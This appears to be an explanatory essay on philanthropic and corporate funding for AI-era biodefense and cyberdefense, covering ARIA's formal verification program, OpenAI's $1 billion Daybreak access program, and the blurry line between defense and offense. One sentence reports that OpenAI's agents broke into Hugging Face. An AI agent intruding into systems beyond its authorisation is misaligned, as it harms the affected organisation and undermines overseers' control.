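Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a much larger funder of biological defense. Its *Request for Proposals* says the biosecurity team has awarded hundreds of millions of dollars and expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026. The team accepted proposals of up to 500 words until May 11 and especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by concrete real-world results.

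Some of its examples are very cheap, such as an air cleaner that uses household textiles instead of special filters and a gel that disinfects the air in an occupied room. Earlier grants supported a stockpile of protective equipment for essential workers. The team has also funded talks among scientists about mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which the team wants to prevent anyone from making. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and might evade the immune system.

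The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the largest long-term plans. OpenAI co-founder Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in mid-2026 the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants covering biological defense, cyber defense, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation also expects to spend $25 billion on AI resilience and curing diseases in the years ahead, but has not said how much will go to resilience.

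Zaremba promised to name the grantees soon. On October 1, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his essay as the program's latest news.

### A billion dollars of AI

OpenAI itself made the biggest single commitment. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it announced on September 3 that it would spend $1 billion on subsidized access to its security models and products, along with training and technical help. It aims for defenders to use all of this within six months. It is giving priority to organizations with few security resources, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

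Even $1 billion can be a small amount for each recipient. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If half of the money went to them, each would get $10,000 worth of AI but no employee to use it. OpenAI is therefore also paying for training through MS-ISAC, which shares threat information and security services among thousands of public bodies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI has not said how many organizations are in the first group.

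The pilot would be easy to evaluate. If more utilities apply than OpenAI and MS-ISAC can train at once, they could choose the first group by lottery and compare how many serious flaws it repairs in six months with how many the waiting utilities repair. So far OpenAI has described only individual successes. For example, after attacks on American water systems, it offered up to $1 million in credits and other help, and says utilities developed and checked patches without shutting anything down.

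Money to pay people is much scarcer than credits. On March 17, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from seven AI and software companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, manage the money. In April, Anthropic gave the same two initiatives $2.5 million of the $4 million in cash it announced with Project Glasswing, and the Apache Software Foundation got the rest.

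### Proving that software is secure

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to give defenders a lasting lead over attackers through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program always does what its specification says. If the specification forbids a certain kind of flaw, the proof rules out every flaw of that kind at once, whereas testing can only find flaws one at a time.

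Such proofs have been extremely slow to write. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 years of one person's work, or roughly 340 lines a year. At that pace, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years.

AI could make this much faster by searching for proofs. A small, trusted program can check each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. In one large benchmark, models received only a specification and had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

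ARIA set aside £20 million in May 2026 for three to six "blue teams", which would each get about £2.5–3.5 million to build secure components such as firewalls. The work runs in eight-week cycles, and in the seventh week an independent "red team" attacks what the blue teams have built. The red team is necessary because a proof shows only that a component meets its specification, which may leave out an attack that nobody thought of.

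Proofs also can't protect a hospital whose employee gives a password to a criminal. ARIA estimates that attacks on the code itself account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, while deception, bad settings and compromised suppliers account for much of the rest. As of December 3, the website of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program still said the agency would announce the winning teams in the coming months, so there are no results yet. But an earlier DARPA program, HACMS, is an encouraging precedent. It used formal methods to protect real vehicles, including a helicopter, and the vehicles withstood intense attacks by professional testers.

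### How do funders decide what is defensive?

Some funders refuse to support offensive work. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* lists a $1 million OpenAI program that does not consider "offensive-security projects." This rule excludes applicants who want to write malicious software, but those with a tool that finds flaws can honestly call it defensive.

ARIA requires applicants to say which attacker they want to stop, exactly what they will prove and what they are assuming. It rejects vague claims and projects that nobody is likely to use. It also screens applicants for national security risks.

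These checks mostly test whether a defense will work. Checking for spillover would also mean testing what else people could do with it. ARIA's red team could do this with little extra effort by spending a day of each cycle trying to attack somebody else's software with a blue team's tools.

Research on safeguards can have spillover too. In its call, Coefficient Giving invites studies of which biological datasets an AI model would need before it could help with dangerous work. Governments could use the results to decide which data to protect, but an attacker could also learn from them which data to look for. Keeping such results confidential, as Microsoft's team did with its redesigned toxins, would remove most of the danger. The call does not mention checking projects for this risk, but Coefficient Giving could do so during the one to two months it spends investigating promising projects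 before funding them.

Buterin has tried to take such decisions away from a few experts. Under quadratic funding, which the Gitcoin Grants program uses, ordinary people donate to projects and a central fund adds money. If the donations are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project's total is

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2} + \dots\right)^2$$

If one person gives a project $100, the project gets $100 and the fund adds nothing. If 100 people give $1 each, the formula sets the total at $10,000, and the fund adds $9,900, or a fraction of that if it runs short. The formula rewards broad support, but Buterin admits that it can turn into a popularity contest that favors visible projects. A library buried deep inside other software may get nothing because few people see it.

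In deep funding, Buterin's newer method, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two libraries contributed more to a particular program. AI models then estimate the answers for all the other pairs, and the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers determine how much each project gets. This should help the buried library. But neither method reduces a project's funding for the harm it does, so a popular tool for breaking into networks could be well funded under both.

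### When "defensive" is only a label

Calling work defensive can attract money and goodwill even if the label doesn't change the work. Buterin noticed in 2025 that some people who called themselves d/acc described their focus as "OFFENSE". Others were enthusiastic about decentralized AI but, in his view, paid too little attention to defense.

Companies can also use the term loosely. OpenAI describes Rosalind Biodefense as defensive acceleration, but GPT-Rosalind is a general model for the life sciences. The program is defensive because of who gets access and what they plan to build. In its biodefense plan, OpenAI says it will "advance capability and safety together", which is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development.

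OpenAI could reasonably reply that patching and exploiting require much the same knowledge, so choosing who gets the models is often the only practical way to favor defense. Its $1 billion program gives priority to utilities and local governments that might not have bought the models otherwise. But the program also brings OpenAI future customers, and the announcement came at a useful time for the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been under more scrutiny since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

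ARIA plans to release its verification tools and examples as open source, which could unintentionally help improve general AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes the program's director, David Dalrymple, as saying that leading AI companies are eager for hard new tasks on which to train their next models. ARIA's release could supply such tasks. A verified firewall gives an attacker almost nothing to copy, but a model trained to prove programs correct may also get better at finding flaws in other programs. Defenders could easily benefit more than attackers, since the same models would make verification cheaper for everyone.

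Funders can test whether a grant labeled "defensive" favors defense by asking what would have happened without it. If an AI company would have built the same product anyway, the grant makes the company richer without changing the order in which technologies arrive.

### Is it enough money?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers for AI. The cash in the programs above comes to about $300 million:

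- more than $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation
- more than $100 million from Coefficient Giving
- about $35 million from Buterin
- about $27 million from ARIA
- $12.5 million through the Linux Foundation

That is about a dollar for every $1,300 of the companies' spending. Adding OpenAI's $1 billion program makes it a dollar for every $300. The comparison is rough, because some of the money covers several years and some pays for things other than AI.

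Although the ratio looks terrible, it doesn't measure how much the defensive money can achieve. Suppose all those data centers bring both an attack and its defense forward by six months. If the attack was going to arrive 24 months before the defense, it still does, and at a constant risk of 10% a year during that gap, the chance of disaster stays at 18%. A small project that speeds up only the defense by six months shortens the gap to 18 months and lowers the chance to 14%.

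Some useful projects are small. In early November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch. If engineers cost $200,000 a year and each could repair one flaw a week, fixing them all would cost about $18 million. It would be harder to find engineers who know the code well enough for the maintainers to accept their patches.

Spending on general AI can also produce capabilities that defensive funders would otherwise pay for. ARIA had planned to give a nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine learning for its verification tools. It canceled the award in November 2025 because leading models had improved so fast that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills without it. ARIA could then spend the money on things that no AI company was likely to build.

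Money matters much more when a defense has to reach millions of people. If a reusable respirator costs $20, giving one to each of 50 million essential workers would cost $1 billion, about ten times what Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to direct in a year. Better AI won't make the respirators much cheaper, and only governments routinely spend that much on this kind of protection.

### Institutions and diplomacy

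In 2026, the blog The Course Correct criticized reliance on defensive inventions at the expense of institutions and alliances. Clifford's announcement is a good example of this reliance. He contrasts two ways to reduce danger, "blunt the spear" and "strengthen the shield", and says better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch." His first example is missile defense, which he thinks could have prevented the catastrophe in a book about nuclear war. But a good missile shield can also make its owner more willing to strike first.

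Clifford says that technology alone won't save us, and other funders already pay for work on institutions. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call invited campaigns for mandatory DNA screening, legal systems for reporting biological threats, and international talks on mirror life. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another Coefficient Giving program, worth $10–30 million, for research and policy on AI and health, especially in poorer countries. The program is expressly not meant for developing new AI tools. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience.

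These programs address only part of the criticism. They mostly concern laws and research within countries, while The Course Correct called for more attention to relations between countries. OpenAI's grantees may also hesitate to recommend rules that would hurt OpenAI. Philanthropists can pay for experts from rival countries to meet, but only governments can form an alliance or sign a treaty.

### Governments also buy offense

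Governments that fund defensive AI are also major buyers of offensive capabilities. R&D World mentions Rosalind Biodefense alongside a $200 million Defense Department pilot with OpenAI and the use of OpenAI's models at the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The department described the pilot as covering both warfighting and office work. In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that included $1 billion for offensive cyber operations, more than three times the roughly $300 million in cash from the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Buterin, ARIA and the Linux Foundation combined.

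A government's purchase of AI for cyber defense can also help it with offense. In September 2026, OpenAI offered every verified government body half-price access to its models for common defensive work. These bodies can also apply for full-price access to models that help find flaws and test exploits. OpenAI sells these models for defense, but some agencies that protect government networks also break into foreign ones, and what their staff learn from the tools could be useful for both.

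Governments also compete with software makers for newly discovered flaws. In 2019, the broker Zerodium, which said it sold mainly to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. The largest bounty for any flaw in BountyBench was $30,485. Software makers can offer more, as Apple did in 2025 when it raised its top bounty to $2 million. Apple patches the flaws it buys, while an intelligence agency usually leaves a flaw open for as long as it wants to use it.

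Some offensive work may make a country safer, such as by helping it disrupt a ransomware gang. But a government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds or steals it. In 2017, criminals used an exploit stolen from the NSA in an attack that hit British hospitals. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. If AI helps such an agency find 10,000 flaws and the agency discloses 91% of them, up to 900 could remain secret.
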